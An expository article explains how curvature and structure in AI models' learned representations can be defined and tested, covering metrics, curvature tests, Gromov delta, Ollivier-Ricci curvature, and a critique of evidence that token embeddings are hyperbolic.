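# The Geometry of Learned Representations in AI Models: Testing for Curvature and Structure

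## What does it mean for a model's representations to have a geometry?

When a language model processes the word "Tuesday", or an image model processes a photograph of a dog, each layer of its neural network (one stage of the calculation) produces a new list of numbers. The list has a fixed length, often in the thousands, and researchers call it the activation, or representation, of the input at that layer. Just as two numbers specify a point on a map and three specify a point in a room, four thousand numbers specify a point in a space of four thousand dimensions. The geometry of a model's representations is the arrangement of these points, including which ones lie close together, whether they fall along a line, around a loop or across a surface, and whether that surface is flat or curved.

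Researchers with access to a model's internals can measure the points directly. Without that access, they can ask the model how similar various things are and look for a space whose distances would explain the answers, as psychologists have long done with people. It is not obvious how much such answers can reveal about the internal points, particularly about their curvature. Part of the difficulty is experimental. The terms also need defining, because a set of points has no geometry until someone chooses a distance, and papers use "curvature" for largely unrelated quantities.

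### From an input to a point

Most large language models are transformers, networks that first cut a text into tokens (words or pieces of words). As *Curved Inference* (2025) describes the process, the model looks up each token in a table of learned vectors, a vector being just a list of numbers, and starts from the entry it finds there, the token's embedding. Every layer then adds two further vectors. An attention component gathers information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward component transforms each position on its own. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

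h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + Δ(attention) + Δ(feed-forward),

where h(ℓ) is the token's vector after layer ℓ. After twenty layers the vector for "Tuesday" in "the meeting is on Tuesday" is therefore the table entry plus forty additions. The same word in another sentence starts from the same entry and ends up somewhere else. After the last layer the model rescales the vector, multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token. Everything a user sees comes out of that final step, but a researcher with access can copy out the vector at any layer. Older systems such as Word2Vec and GloVe have only the table: each word has one embedding, whatever the sentence.

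### Choosing a distance

A metric is a rule that gives the distance between any two points. The distance must be zero from a point to itself, positive between different points, and the same in both directions. It must also obey the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Many rules meet these conditions, and they can give very different distances between the same two points.

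The most familiar distance is straight-line, or Euclidean, distance. Much work on language models instead uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which ignores their lengths. One minus the cosine is often used as a distance, but it is not strictly a metric because it can violate the triangle inequality. For vectors pointing at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, it gives 0.29 for each 45-degree step but 1 for the full 90 degrees. The angle itself does obey the triangle inequality. How much Euclidean distance and cosine similarity disagree depends on how much the vectors vary in length. Quigley (2026), in *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, ranked 20,000 pairs of words by both measures. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.77 for GloVe and 0.09 for Word2Vec, whose vectors vary more in length.

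One can also measure distance along the shape that the points form. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or the equivalent in more dimensions, and it often lies inside a larger space. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021), a review of the same questions in brains, gives a simple example with two neurons that respond to the orientation of an edge. Each neuron's response rises and falls as a sine wave while the edge turns. If the two waves are a quarter of a cycle apart, plotting one response against the other traces a circle; a different offset squashes the circle into an ellipse. The space has two dimensions, but the responses lie on a one-dimensional curve within it.

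Suppose we mark points along a path on a manifold and add up the distances between neighbouring points. The path's length is the value this sum approaches as the points get denser. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) use this definition for representations in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. The shortest path between two points that stays within the manifold is a geodesic. On the Earth's surface, for example, geodesics follow great circles.

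Straight-line distance and distance along a curve can differ even with seven points. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) found that the language model Llama 3.1 8B's activations for the days of the week fall in order around a loop. Suppose, as an idealisation, that the loop were a circle of radius 1 with the days evenly spaced. Monday and Tuesday would be 0.87 apart in a straight line and 0.90 apart along the circle, and Monday and Thursday would be 1.95 and 2.69 apart. Thursday would be three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is along the circle, but only a little over twice as far in a straight line. For the real activations, Wurgaft and colleagues had to fit a smooth curve through the average activation for each day, so distances along the curve depend partly on the fit.

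Once the metric is settled, the coordinates matter less. Kriegeskorte and Wei define a representational geometry as the full set of pairwise distances among the responses to a set of stimuli. Rotating all the points together changes their coordinates but not these distances. A mapping that preserves all distances is an isometry. A scaled isometry multiplies them all by the same factor, as an accurate floor plan does. Modell and colleagues prove that such a relation can hold between a concept and its representation. If the cosine similarity of nearby points depends smoothly on the squared distance between the things they represent, and falls as that distance grows, then lengths along the manifold are proportional to lengths in the concept. On a curve representing years, the stretch from 1910 to 1920 would be the same length as the stretch from 1950 to 1960, however the curve twists.

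A network's representations can be stretched and squeezed, not just rotated, without changing its outputs. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, considers a layer whose vector h is multiplied by a matrix W. If h is replaced by Dh, where D is any invertible matrix, and W by WD⁻¹, the two changes cancel and the output stays the same, even though D may stretch some directions and squeeze others. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, one such change left every prediction unchanged but shifted the cosine similarity between pairs of inputs by 0.13 on average. The overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical sets. The overlap was the same in a small image-recognition network.

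It is less clear how far this carries over to language models. A transformer repeatedly divides each vector by a measure of its size, which an arbitrary D would change, so there is less freedom to choose D than in Cain's networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) mentions normalisation as a way to fix Euclidean coordinates, but also constructs a comparison that does not need them fixed. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) replace the ordinary rule for lengths and angles with one computed from the representations, arguing that the ordinary rule does not fully capture their geometry. The straight-line metric is currently a convenient convention, so an argument that relies on it should include a reason for using it.

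### Intrinsic and extrinsic curvature

Rolling a sheet of paper into a cylinder doesn't change the length of any line drawn on it. The textbook *What is differential geometry* (2020) describes the rolling as a map that sends the point (x, y) in the plane to (cos x, sin x, y) in space. Small triangles and circles measured along the paper give the same results before and after rolling, so the sheet has no intrinsic curvature, which is curvature that can be detected from distances within the surface. The rolled sheet does have extrinsic curvature, which is the bending of a surface within the larger space that contains it. Which kind an observer detects depends on how distance is measured. Opposite sides of this cylinder are 2 apart in a straight line through the middle, but π (about 3.14) apart along the paper.

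Orange peel, by contrast, tears or stretches when pressed flat, because a sphere is intrinsically curved.

Intrinsic curvature requires at least a surface, so a curve has none. An ant on a wire can measure only how far it has walked, and straightening a coiled wire doesn't change any length along it. Several of the structures that researchers have found in language models, such as those for days and years, are curves. The loop of weekdays bends through activation space and closes on itself, but it has no intrinsic curvature, positive or negative.

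### Spaces of constant curvature

On most curved surfaces the intrinsic curvature varies. An egg, for example, curves more sharply at the pointed end. A space has constant curvature if its curvature is the same at every point and, in more than two dimensions, in every direction. Spaces of constant curvature have only three possible local geometries, apart from scale. The table gives the circumference of a circle in each geometry, with its radius r measured along the surface.

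| Space | Curvature | Angles of a triangle | Circumference | r = 0.1 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | +1 | more than 180° | 2π sin r | 0.627 | 5.29 | 0.89 |
| Euclidean | 0 | exactly 180° | 2πr | 0.628 | 6.28 | 18.85 |
| Hyperbolic | −1 | less than 180° | 2π sinh r | 0.629 | 7.38 | 62.94 |

On a globe, the triangle formed by the North Pole and two points on the equator a quarter-turn apart has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. As a circle around the pole increases in radius, its circumference grows more slowly than it would on a flat surface, reaches its maximum at the equator, and shrinks to zero at the South Pole. In hyperbolic space, the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, and the shortfall is proportional to the triangle's area, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nineteenth Century Geometry* explains. The circumference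 of a hyperbolic circle grows exponentially with its radius.

The hyperbolic formula follows from the metric. Alvarado (2026), in *What Survives Composition?*, a survey of networks built on hyperbolic space, gives it in polar form, which for curvature −1 is

ds² = dr² + sinh²(r) dω².

In hyperbolic space, a small step outward has length dr, and a small change of direction dω at distance r from the origin has length sinh r dω. A full circle of radius r therefore has circumference 2π sinh r, which grows roughly exponentially at large r. The number of branches in a family tree or taxonomy also multiplies at each level, so hyperbolic space has room for them long after flat space becomes crowded. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperbolic Large Language Models*, argue for building language models on hyperbolic space for this reason, and add that the token embeddings of ordinary models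 already show significant hyperbolicity.

At a radius of 0.1, the three circumferences differ by less than half a percent. Any smooth space looks flat close up, so Alvarado points out that a network whose points all stay near the centre is using an almost Euclidean region, whatever curvature its designers assigned. Curvature depends on how distances are defined, so a surface's appearance doesn't determine it. A hemisphere with its usual distances is positively curved, but dividing every small length on it by the height above the base turns it into a model of hyperbolic space, which is negatively curved.

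Constant curvature is a strong claim. A space has constant curvature exactly when figures can move freely within it without changing size or shape, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Bernhard Riemann. In a typical curved space, the only way to preserve all distances is to leave every point where it is. If the space of a model's word meanings had constant curvature, a triangle formed by three bird names could be moved among the legal terms with every side and angle unchanged. There is no obvious reason why training a language model would produce such a space.

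Two spaces also have constant curvature by definition, whatever the model has learned. The full space of activations is flat under straight-line distance, and the set of all vectors of length 1 is a sphere when distance is measured by angle. A claim of constant curvature is therefore informative about the model only if it concerns the surface on which the activations actually lie, or the distances that the model's behaviour reflects. The freedom that Cain describes complicates claims about that surface, because an invertible matrix leaves the whole space flat but can turn a sphere inside it into an ellipsoid, whose curvature varies from point to point. Two networks with identical outputs could then differ in whether their activations lie on a surface of constant curvature.

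### What papers call curvature

Papers on AI models also use "curvature" for a property of neighbour graphs, which differs from the curvature of a space described so far. A neighbour graph links every point to its nearest neighbours, fifteen of them in Quigley's study. The Ollivier-Ricci curvature of a link can be defined using two equal piles of sand, one for each linked point. Half of each pile sits on its point, and the rest is spread evenly over that point's neighbours. The curvature is 1 − W/d, where d is the distance between the two points and W is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. When the neighbourhoods overlap heavily, W is small and the curvature is positive. Positive curvature of this kind doesn't indicate a sphere, because neighbourhoods also overlap in random clouds of points. Quigley notes that points drawn from a Gaussian distribution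 in ordinary flat space already have positive average curvature.

Other papers use "curvature" to mean a turning angle. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) defines local curvature as the angle between consecutive steps, where each step runs from one token's activation to the next token's. *Curved Inference* uses the word for the bending of a single token's path from layer to layer, and Wurgaft and colleagues use it for the bends in their fitted curves. These are all extrinsic measures, and a path can turn by any amount in a flat space. Three points picked independently at random in a space of many dimensions, with no preferred direction, typically give a turning angle of about 120 degrees.

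### Probes, steering and closed models

Common tools for studying and controlling models assume something about geometry. A probe is a simple model trained to read some property from activations, such as whether a sentence is true. Most probes are linear, meaning they look for the property along a straight direction. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies models that control robots, points out that such a probe registers only a few directions, so the activations can form any shape in the others without affecting its accuracy. Steering changes a model's output by changing its activations while it runs, usually by adding a fixed vector. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that this method assumes a flat space. If the natural activations for different days lie on a loop, a straight line from one day to another leaves the loop and passes through states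 that the model does not normally enter.

Many companies sell access to a model's answers but keep its activations private. Outside researchers cannot fit a curve to activations they cannot see, so they can only infer such a model's internal geometry from its behaviour.

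## How can distances show whether a space is curved, and whether evenly?

The rules for triangles differ between flat, spherical and hyperbolic space, so a table of distances between points can reveal curvature even without the points' coordinates. Tests based on distances therefore apply both to distances measured between a model's activations and to distances inferred from its answers. These tests differ a good deal in how many points they need, how noise affects them, and what besides curvature can produce the same result.

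### The midpoint test

Three points, each at distance 1 from the other two, form a triangle. The line from one corner to the midpoint of the opposite side is called the median, and its length, m, depends on the curvature of the space. The median divides the triangle into two mirror-image halves. Each half has a right angle at the midpoint, a longest side of 1, and shorter sides of ½ and m.

In the plane, Pythagoras' theorem gives 1² = (½)² + m², so m = √3/2, or 0.866.

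On a sphere of radius 1, the distance between two points equals the angle between the lines joining them to the centre. Suppose two points lie at distances r and s from the north pole, in directions that differ by an angle θ. Multiplying out their coordinates gives the cosine of the distance D between them:

cos D = cos r cos s + sin r sin s cos θ.

If θ is a right angle, the last term is zero. With the midpoint at the pole, the formula becomes cos 1 = cos ½ cos m, so cos m = 0.5403/0.8776 = 0.6157 and m is about 0.908.

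For the hyperbolic plane of curvature −1, Alvarado gives the corresponding law:

cosh D = cosh r cosh s − sinh r sinh s cos θ.

The last term vanishes again, leaving cosh m = cosh 1/cosh ½ = 1.5431/1.1276 = 1.3684, so m is about 0.834. Positive curvature lengthens the median and negative curvature shortens it.

Wilkins-Reeves and McCormick (2022), in *Asymptotically Normal Estimation of Network Curvature*, turn this into a way of estimating curvature from any triangle. Let x be the corner, y and z the ends of the opposite side, and m now the midpoint. We can write the law of cosines once for each half of the triangle. The two angles at m add up to 180 degrees, so their cosines are equal and opposite, and adding the two equations removes them. For positive curvature K this leaves

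cos(√K d(x,y)) + cos(√K d(x,z)) = 2 cos(√K d(x,m)) cos(√K d(y,z)/2).

For negative curvature, cosh replaces cos and the size of K replaces K. Given the four distances, one solves for K.

The midpoint makes the answer unique. Four points at distance 1 from each other can be the corners of a regular tetrahedron in flat three-dimensional space. They also fit on the surface of a sphere of radius 0.523, whose curvature is 3.65, so no calculation on those distances alone can distinguish the flat space from the sphere.

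A single triangle with sides of 1 cannot refute the claim that a space has constant curvature, even with an exact midpoint. The triangle's median grows from 0.5 to 1.5 as K rises from minus infinity to 4.39, the largest curvature at which the triangle still fits on a sphere. These are also the shortest and longest medians that the triangle inequality allows, so every measurement in between matches some constant curvature.

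An experimenter can sometimes ask for a midpoint directly, as psychologists have done with human observers. A fixed set of points may not contain a midpoint. In that case, Wilkins-Reeves and McCormick use the point closest to being one and calculate upper and lower limits on K that allow for the gap. The error in K grows roughly in proportion to the gap. Nearly equilateral triangles give the least noisy estimates, and long thin ones are often useless.

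### Why small triangles look flat

How much the median changes depends on the triangle's size relative to the radius of curvature, R = 1/√|K|. The table gives the medians of equilateral triangles in spaces with R = 1.

| Side | Sphere | Plane | Hyperbolic plane | Sphere's excess over plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08664 | 0.08660 | 0.08657 | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 0.438 | 0.433 | 0.429 | 1.1% |
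| 1 | 0.908 | 0.866 | 0.834 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 2.450 | 1.732 | 1.539 | 41% |

Expanding the cosines for a small side s gives a median of about (√3/2) s (1 + Ks²/24). The relative effect of curvature therefore shrinks with the square of the side, so a triangle with sides a tenth as long shows about a hundredth of the effect.

Noise makes this worse. Suppose the space is flat, but a measured median is 1% too long. With sides of 1, the midpoint equation gives a curvature of 0.23. With sides of 0.1, the same 1% error gives 23, the curvature of a sphere with a radius of about 0.2. Small triangles can't distinguish weak curvature from none, and noisy distances can also make a flat space look strongly curved. A sample has to spread over a good part of the radius of curvature, which nobody knows in advance, before its distances are informative.

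### Testing a whole table of distances

With many points, we can test whether all their distances fit a given space at once. The usual method converts the distances into a table of inner products. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The table is a matrix, and an eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. If the table has a negative eigenvalue, no ordinary vectors could have produced it.

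For flat space, double-centring replaces each squared distance d² with −½(d² − row mean − column mean + overall mean), which gives the inner products of the points' positions measured from their common centre. For a sphere of curvature K, cos(√K d) is already the inner product of two vectors of length 1. For hyperbolic space, cosh(√|K| d) corresponds to a modified inner product in which one coordinate counts with the opposite sign. *Identifying the Latent Space Geometry of Network Models Through Analysis of Curvature* (Lubold, Chandrasekhar and McCormick, 2020) bases its tests on these classical conditions, which the table lists with R for the radius of curvature.

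| Space | Entry for a pair at distance d | Signs required | Dimension of the space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | double-centred d² | no negative eigenvalues | number of positive ones |
| Spherical | cos(d/R) | no negative eigenvalues | number of positive ones, minus 1 |
| Hyperbolic | cosh(d/R) | exactly one positive eigenvalue | number of negative ones |

For example, six points on a globe of radius 1 could be the two poles and four points a quarter-turn apart on the equator. Along the surface, opposite points are π apart and all other pairs are π/2 apart. The spherical matrix with K = 1 has entries of −1 for opposite points, 0 for other pairs and 1 on the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0. None is negative and three are positive, which correctly indicates a two-dimensional sphere. The flat matrix for the same distances has eigenvalues of 4.93 (three times), 0, and −2.47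 (twice). The negative eigenvalues mean that the points don't fit in flat space of any dimension. The hyperbolic matrix has three positive eigenvalues at every curvature, but points in hyperbolic space would give only one.

If K is unknown, one can try different values until the eigenvalues that should be zero are zero. For the globe, the spherical matrix has two eigenvalues of −0.49 at K = 0.5, and they reach zero only at K = 1. In *Spherical and Hyperbolic Embeddings of Data*, Wilson, Hancock and colleagues similarly choose the radius that brings an eigenvalue that should be zero closest to zero. To measure how badly a flat fit fails, they add up the absolute values of its eigenvalues and take the share that comes from negative ones. For the globe this share is exactly a quarter.

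If we instead measure distances in straight lines through the globe, opposite points are 2 apart and other pairs are √2 apart. The flat matrix then has eigenvalues 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, so the points fit perfectly in flat three-dimensional space. Yet both sets of distances put the pairs in the same order, because a longer arc always has a longer chord. We therefore cannot tell from the order alone whether the points lie on a curved surface or in a flat space with one more dimension. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (Victor, Aguilar and Waraich, 2025) raises the same general problem for experiments on perception. Someone's choices about which of two items is more like a third may reveal only the order of the distances, and a change that preserves the order can alter both the curvature and the dimension of the fitted space.

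Even with exact distances, the matrix test also can't identify the curvature of some sets of points unless the number of dimensions is limited. If n points need n − 1 flat dimensions, all n − 1 relevant eigenvalues are strictly positive. A slight change to the matrix leaves them positive, so the points also fit exactly in a slightly curved sphere and in a slightly curved hyperbolic space. This is true of the four corners of the tetrahedron, and would normally be true of two thousand activations with four thousand coordinates each.

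Weak curvature is hard to detect here for the same reason as with triangles. When d is small compared with R, cos(d/R) is approximately 1 − d²/2R². Apart from a constant, the spherical matrix then contains only squared distances, and Wilson and colleagues show that it gives the flat solution. Noise also makes eigenvalues that should be zero slightly positive or negative, so Lubold and colleagues use resampling to estimate how far noise alone would move them. Their proof that the method finds the right geometry from good enough distances assumes that the true curvature is either zero or at least some fixed amount away from zero.

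### Gromov delta

Gromov delta measures how far distances depart from those of a tree, where the distance between two points is the length of the path along the branches. Four points a, b, c and d can be paired off in three ways. For each pairing, add the two distances:

d(a,b) + d(c,d), d(a,c) + d(b,d), and d(a,d) + d(b,c).

Delta for the four points is half the difference between the largest sum and the second largest. For a whole space, delta is the largest value for any four of its points (strictly, the smallest number that none of these values exceeds).

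On a tree, delta is always zero. Suppose a and b hang from one end of a branch, and c and d from the other. Pairing a with b and c with d avoids the middle branch. The other two pairings each cross it twice, so their sums are the two largest and are equal.

Consider three sets of four points:

- The corners of a unit square have sides of 1 and diagonals of √2. The sums are 2.828, 2 and 2, so delta is 0.414.
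- Four leaves at the ends of a star's arms, each of length 1, are all 2 apart along the arms. Every sum is 4, so delta is 0.
- Four points in flat space that are all 2 apart, the corners of a regular tetrahedron, have the same distances as the leaves. Delta is again 0.

As the last case shows, a delta of zero means only that a tree could reproduce the distances between the points, not that the points came from a tree. Points along a straight line also give zero, since a line is a tree without side branches. Points drawn at random in a space of many dimensions tend to be nearly the same distance apart, like the corners of the tetrahedron, so delta can be small compared with their distances even though the points have no branching structure.

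Delta becomes more informative as the figure grows. Enlarging a flat square increases delta in proportion, so the ratio of delta to the diagonal stays at 0.293. In the hyperbolic plane of curvature −1, delta is 0.487 for a square whose corners lie 1 from its centre and 0.693 for one whose corners lie 5 from its centre. It never exceeds the natural logarithm of 2, which is also 0.693 to three decimal places, so at large scales the hyperbolic plane resembles a tree. The comparison requires a sample that reaches far enough out, and the ratio of delta to the diameter (the largest distance in the sample) matters more than delta itself.

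Four points equally spaced around a circle, with distances measured along it, give a ratio of 0.5. Four points equally spaced around a sphere's equator give the same ratio, since the equator is a circle. A high ratio can therefore come from a loop, which has no intrinsic curvature.

Checking every set of four points in a large sample is impractical, because two thousand points contain more than 600 billion such sets. Quigley instead takes the largest delta among 50,000 randomly chosen sets and divides it by the diameter. Sampling can make this ratio too low but not too high. Khrulkov and colleagues proposed low values as a sign that data suit hyperbolic embeddings. Quigley notes that they use twice this ratio, so published values need converting before comparison.

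Victor and colleagues have developed a test for trees that uses only the order of distances. The strictest version tests for trees in which the distance between two leaves depends on the height of their first common ancestor. In such a tree, the two largest distances among any three leaves must be equal, and people's choices can show whether they are. A looser version covers all trees. A line counts as a tree, so items that fail the looser test can't vary along a single dimension either.

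### Overlapping neighbourhoods

Ollivier-Ricci curvature, the sand-pile measure on neighbour graphs, is 1 − W/d, where d is the distance between the two points being compared and W is the average distance the sand must travel. Three small graphs, in which every link has length 1, show what determines its sign.

Suppose four points, including x and y, are all linked to each other. Each point's pile has half its sand at that point and a sixth at each of the other three. The piles for x and y differ only at those two points, so a third of the sand must move from x to y. W is therefore ⅓ and the curvature is ⅔. On an endless square grid, shifting the whole pile one step sideways moves the sand the least total distance, so W is 1 and the curvature is 0. In a tree where every point has three neighbours, sand at x's other two neighbours must cross the link between x and y to reach y's other two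 neighbours. This raises W to 4/3, and the curvature is −⅓.

In *Geometry matters*, Torbati, Gaebler and colleagues (2025) apply the measure to judgements of faces and interpret positive values as cohesive neighbourhoods and negative values as bottlenecks or sparse connections. On a finite sample, the measure detects these patterns of connection most directly. For example, the four fully linked points have a curvature of ⅔ even though they could be the corners of a tetrahedron in flat space. Quigley's version uses straight-line distances instead of counting links, but it still depends on how many neighbours two points share, and choosing a different number of neighbours changes the graph.

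This measure can be connected to the curvature of a smooth space, but only under special conditions. Wilkins-Reeves and McCormick point out that it isn't clear whether graph curvatures of this kind approach a limit as a random network grows, or what that limit would be. They cite one exception, a result by van der Hoorn and colleagues for networks in which points are linked only within a small radius. As that radius shrinks to zero, a modified Ollivier-Ricci curvature approaches the Ricci curvature of the underlying space. Ricci curvature in a given direction is a kind of average of the curvatures of all the two-dimensional slices that contain that direction.

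### Growth of volume

Another approach counts how many points lie within distance r of a chosen centre as r increases. If the points are spread evenly, the count is proportional to the volume of a ball of radius r, or the area of a disc in two dimensions. The areas are

- 2π(1 − cos r) on a sphere of curvature 1,
- πr² in the plane, and
- 2π(cosh r − 1) in the hyperbolic plane of curvature −1.

Doubling the radius from 1 to 2 multiplies a disc's area by 3.08 on the sphere, by 4 in the plane and by 5.09 in the hyperbolic plane. In flat space of d dimensions, doubling the radius always multiplies the volume by 2 to the power d, so analysts plot the logarithm of the number of points within a radius against the logarithm of that radius and read the dimension from the slope. In hyperbolic space the slope keeps rising, because volume eventually grows exponentially. According to Alvarado, volume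 in d dimensions with curvature −1 grows roughly as exp((d − 1)r).

Over a narrow range of radii, curvature and dimension are hard to separate. The hyperbolic plane's factor of 5.09 corresponds to a slope of 2.35, which could also come from a flat set with a dimension between 2 and 3. An uneven spread of points can have a larger effect than either. If points in a flat plane follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, doubling the radius around its centre from 1 to 2 multiplies the count by only 2.2. This is less than on the sphere, because the points thin out. A finite sample also runs out of points at its edge. Quigley averages the counts over 200 centres, stops at the 30th percentile of all pairwise distances, and treats the fitted slope as an estimate of dimension. A separate fit checks for exponential growth. The count depends on both volume and density, so it is evidence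 of curvature only if the density is established some other way.

### What a claim of constant curvature requires

All these methods can return a single number for a space whose curvature varies. Wilson and colleagues fitted a sphere to distances measured across the surface of a computer model of a rabbit and got a radius of 0.78. But the typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.21, hardly better than the 0.24 of a flat map. On a real sphere, the spherical fit had an error of 0.003 and the flat map 0.39. An estimate of K is therefore evidence of constant curvature only if the fit is good. An average curvature of zero could also come from a surface that is spherical in one half and hyperbolic in the other.

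If a space has constant curvature, estimates of its curvature K should agree across regions. Wilkins-Reeves and McCormick test this by finding midpoints in different parts of the space and calculating upper and lower limits on K at each. If the lowest upper limit is below the highest lower limit, no single curvature fits them all. They repeat the calculation on resampled data to see how easily noise could cause such a conflict. In simulations with two spheres of curvature 1 and 1.5 joined at a point, the test could detect that the curvature was not constant, and it did so more reliably as the distance estimates improved.

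They then applied it to five coauthorship networks of physicists, estimating the distance between tightly knit groups from how often members of one had written with members of another. In astrophysics, the three best midpoints gave curvatures of −0.014, minus infinity and 0.306. The infinite value means that the measured median was too short for any hyperbolic space, which can happen when a midpoint isn't exact. The test rejected constant curvature for this network, with a p-value of 0.03. It did not reject constant curvature for the other four, where the p-value was 0.24 for one and 1 for the other three. This only weakly supports constant curvature. They explain that for three of these networks the second- and third-best midpoints were poorly placed, so the limits on K were wide and a conflict was hard to detect. A test like this can refute constant curvature, but passing it means little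 unless the test could have detected a variation of the size that matters.

In three or more dimensions, an evenly curved space must have the same curvature in every direction as well as in every region. A space made by combining a sphere with a straight line, so that each point has a position on both, does not meet this requirement. Every location in it is like every other, but a triangle drawn within the sphere gives positive curvature, while one with a side along the line can give zero. The Heisenberg group, a three-dimensional space, also looks the same from every point, yet its curvature (in the usual units) is −¾ for one slice through each point and +¼ for two slices at right angles to it. *Identifiability of Latent Space Network Models on Anisotropic Thurston Geometries* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) studies how well network data can reveal this space and two others like it. As a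 configuration of points shrinks, the difference from the nearest space of constant curvature, or the nearest combination of simpler spaces, quickly becomes tiny. Networks without directed links reveal the geometry only when they are large and enclose large areas, so a few triangles, or many small ones, would probably not be enough to detect it.

Triangles of different sizes should also give the same curvature. Small triangles on a paper cylinder correctly give a curvature of zero. But if three points are equally spaced around the cylinder, 1 apart along the paper, the midpoint between two of them is 1.5 from the third, and the midpoint equation gives a curvature of 4.39. The paper is still flat, but the shortest paths between the three points together go all the way round the cylinder. Activations for weekdays form a loop, and distances measured along it would also falsely indicate a sphere.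 Lubold and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that the space is simply connected, which means that any loop in it can be shrunk to a point. That assumption needs checking for real activations.

Finally, a curved space may appear to fit better for reasons unrelated to curvature. Researchers often compare fits using multidimensional scaling (MDS), which places items in a space so that their distances match measured dissimilarities as closely as possible. The remaining error is called stress. The spaces compared should have the same number of dimensions, since extra dimensions can reduce stress. For example, if only the order of the distances between points on a globe is used, a flat three-dimensional space fits as well as the two-dimensional surface of a sphere.

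The space with less stress can be the wrong one, even when both spaces have the same number of dimensions. In *Geometric Model Selection for Latent Space Network Models*, Wang and Smith (2025) generated networks from points in a flat plane and in a hyperbolic plane, linking nearby points more often. They measured the distance between two points as the number of links on the shortest path between them, fitted both kinds of plane to these distances, and chose the one with less stress. For sparse networks of 100 points or more, this method always chose the hyperbolic plane, even when the network came from the flat one.

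Wang and Smith got better results by estimating how far a hyperbolic fit would outperform a flat one by chance. One test shuffled the links, and the other generated new networks from a flat model fitted to the data. With 200 points, the shuffling test correctly identified 99% of the hyperbolic networks and 70% of the flat ones; the model-based test identified 84% and 79%. On a network of friendships in a karate club, the hyperbolic fit had lower stress than the flat fit (18.2 against 24.7). But the p-values were 0.11 and 0.19, so a gap that large would not be unusual without any hyperbolic structure. This shows only that the case for hyperbolic geometry is weak, though Wang and Smith conclude that flat geometry is the better choice for the club.

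## Do word and token embeddings show more curvature than random points would?

Researchers who build language models on hyperbolic space often argue that the embeddings of ordinary models already look hyperbolic. Their main evidence is that the embeddings have a low Gromov delta relative to the largest distance in the sample. Gromov delta uses sets of four points to measure how far the distances depart from those in a tree. A low ratio supports the argument only if points with no tree structure would give a higher one.

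### Low delta as an argument for hyperbolic models

The practice comes from computer vision. In *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings*, Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2019) ran four sets of photographs through three image-recognition networks and treated the resulting features as points. They used straight-line distances between 1,000 images at a time to calculate relative delta, which is 2δ divided by the diameter. The averages ranged from 0.17 to 0.26, compared with 0 for a tree, 0.18 for points in a hyperbolic disc and 0.97 for points on a sphere. Since the image values were much closer to 0 than to 1, they concluded that image tasks could benefit from hyperbolic embeddings. They also converted relative delta into a recommended curvature, −(0.144/relative delta)², where 0.144 is their value for a hyperbolic disc cut off just short of its edge.

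Yang, B B and colleagues (2024) applied the same measure to token embeddings in *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*. They calculated the relative delta of each prompt's set of token embeddings, then averaged over the prompts in each of four collections of maths problems. The averages were 0.06 to 0.08 for LLaMA3-8B, 0.08 to 0.10 for two older LLaMA models, and 0.11 to 0.12 for Gemma-7B. They compared these with reference values of 0 for a tree, 0.62 for random graphs and 0.99 for a sphere, and inferred a strong tree-like structure. Patil and colleagues cite these results as "compelling empirical evidence" that hyperbolic geometry suits language models.

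Neither set of reference values includes random points in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The scale from 0 to 1 is also misleading. The spheres come out near 1 because their distances run along the surface, whereas the embeddings' distances are straight lines. Any four points in flat space obey Ptolemy's inequality,

d(a,b) d(c,d) ≤ d(a,c) d(b,d) + d(a,d) d(b,c),

and it follows that relative delta cannot exceed 0.586, the value for a square. No set of embeddings could ever have scored close to 1.

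This limit also casts doubt on the largest survey of delta inside language models. In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured every layer of ten open models, using 2,000 sets of four tokens per prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, the median was about 0.995 in the middle layers and between 0.55 and 0.68 in the last layer, depending on the type of prompt. They interpret the drop as a move towards tree-like structure. But their formula divides delta by the diameter without doubling it, and they use straight-line distances, so no value should exceed 0.293. The published numbers must come from some other calculation, and until someone explains it, the drop is poor evidence of tree-like structure.

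### Why random points look like a tree

Random points in many dimensions have low deltas because they are nearly the same distance apart, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. If we pick two directions at random in d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The distance between two vectors of length 1 is √(2 − 2 cos θ), so the distances cluster around √2 with a relative spread of roughly 1/(2√d). The spread is 2.9% in 300 dimensions and 0.8% in 4,096, the number of dimensions in LLaMA-7B's embeddings.

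As the distances become more alike, delta shrinks towards zero, but the diameter does not. Relative delta therefore falls as dimensions are added, even though the points have no branching structure. Khrulkov and colleagues used a two-dimensional sphere and disc for comparison, and distances vary widely in two dimensions.

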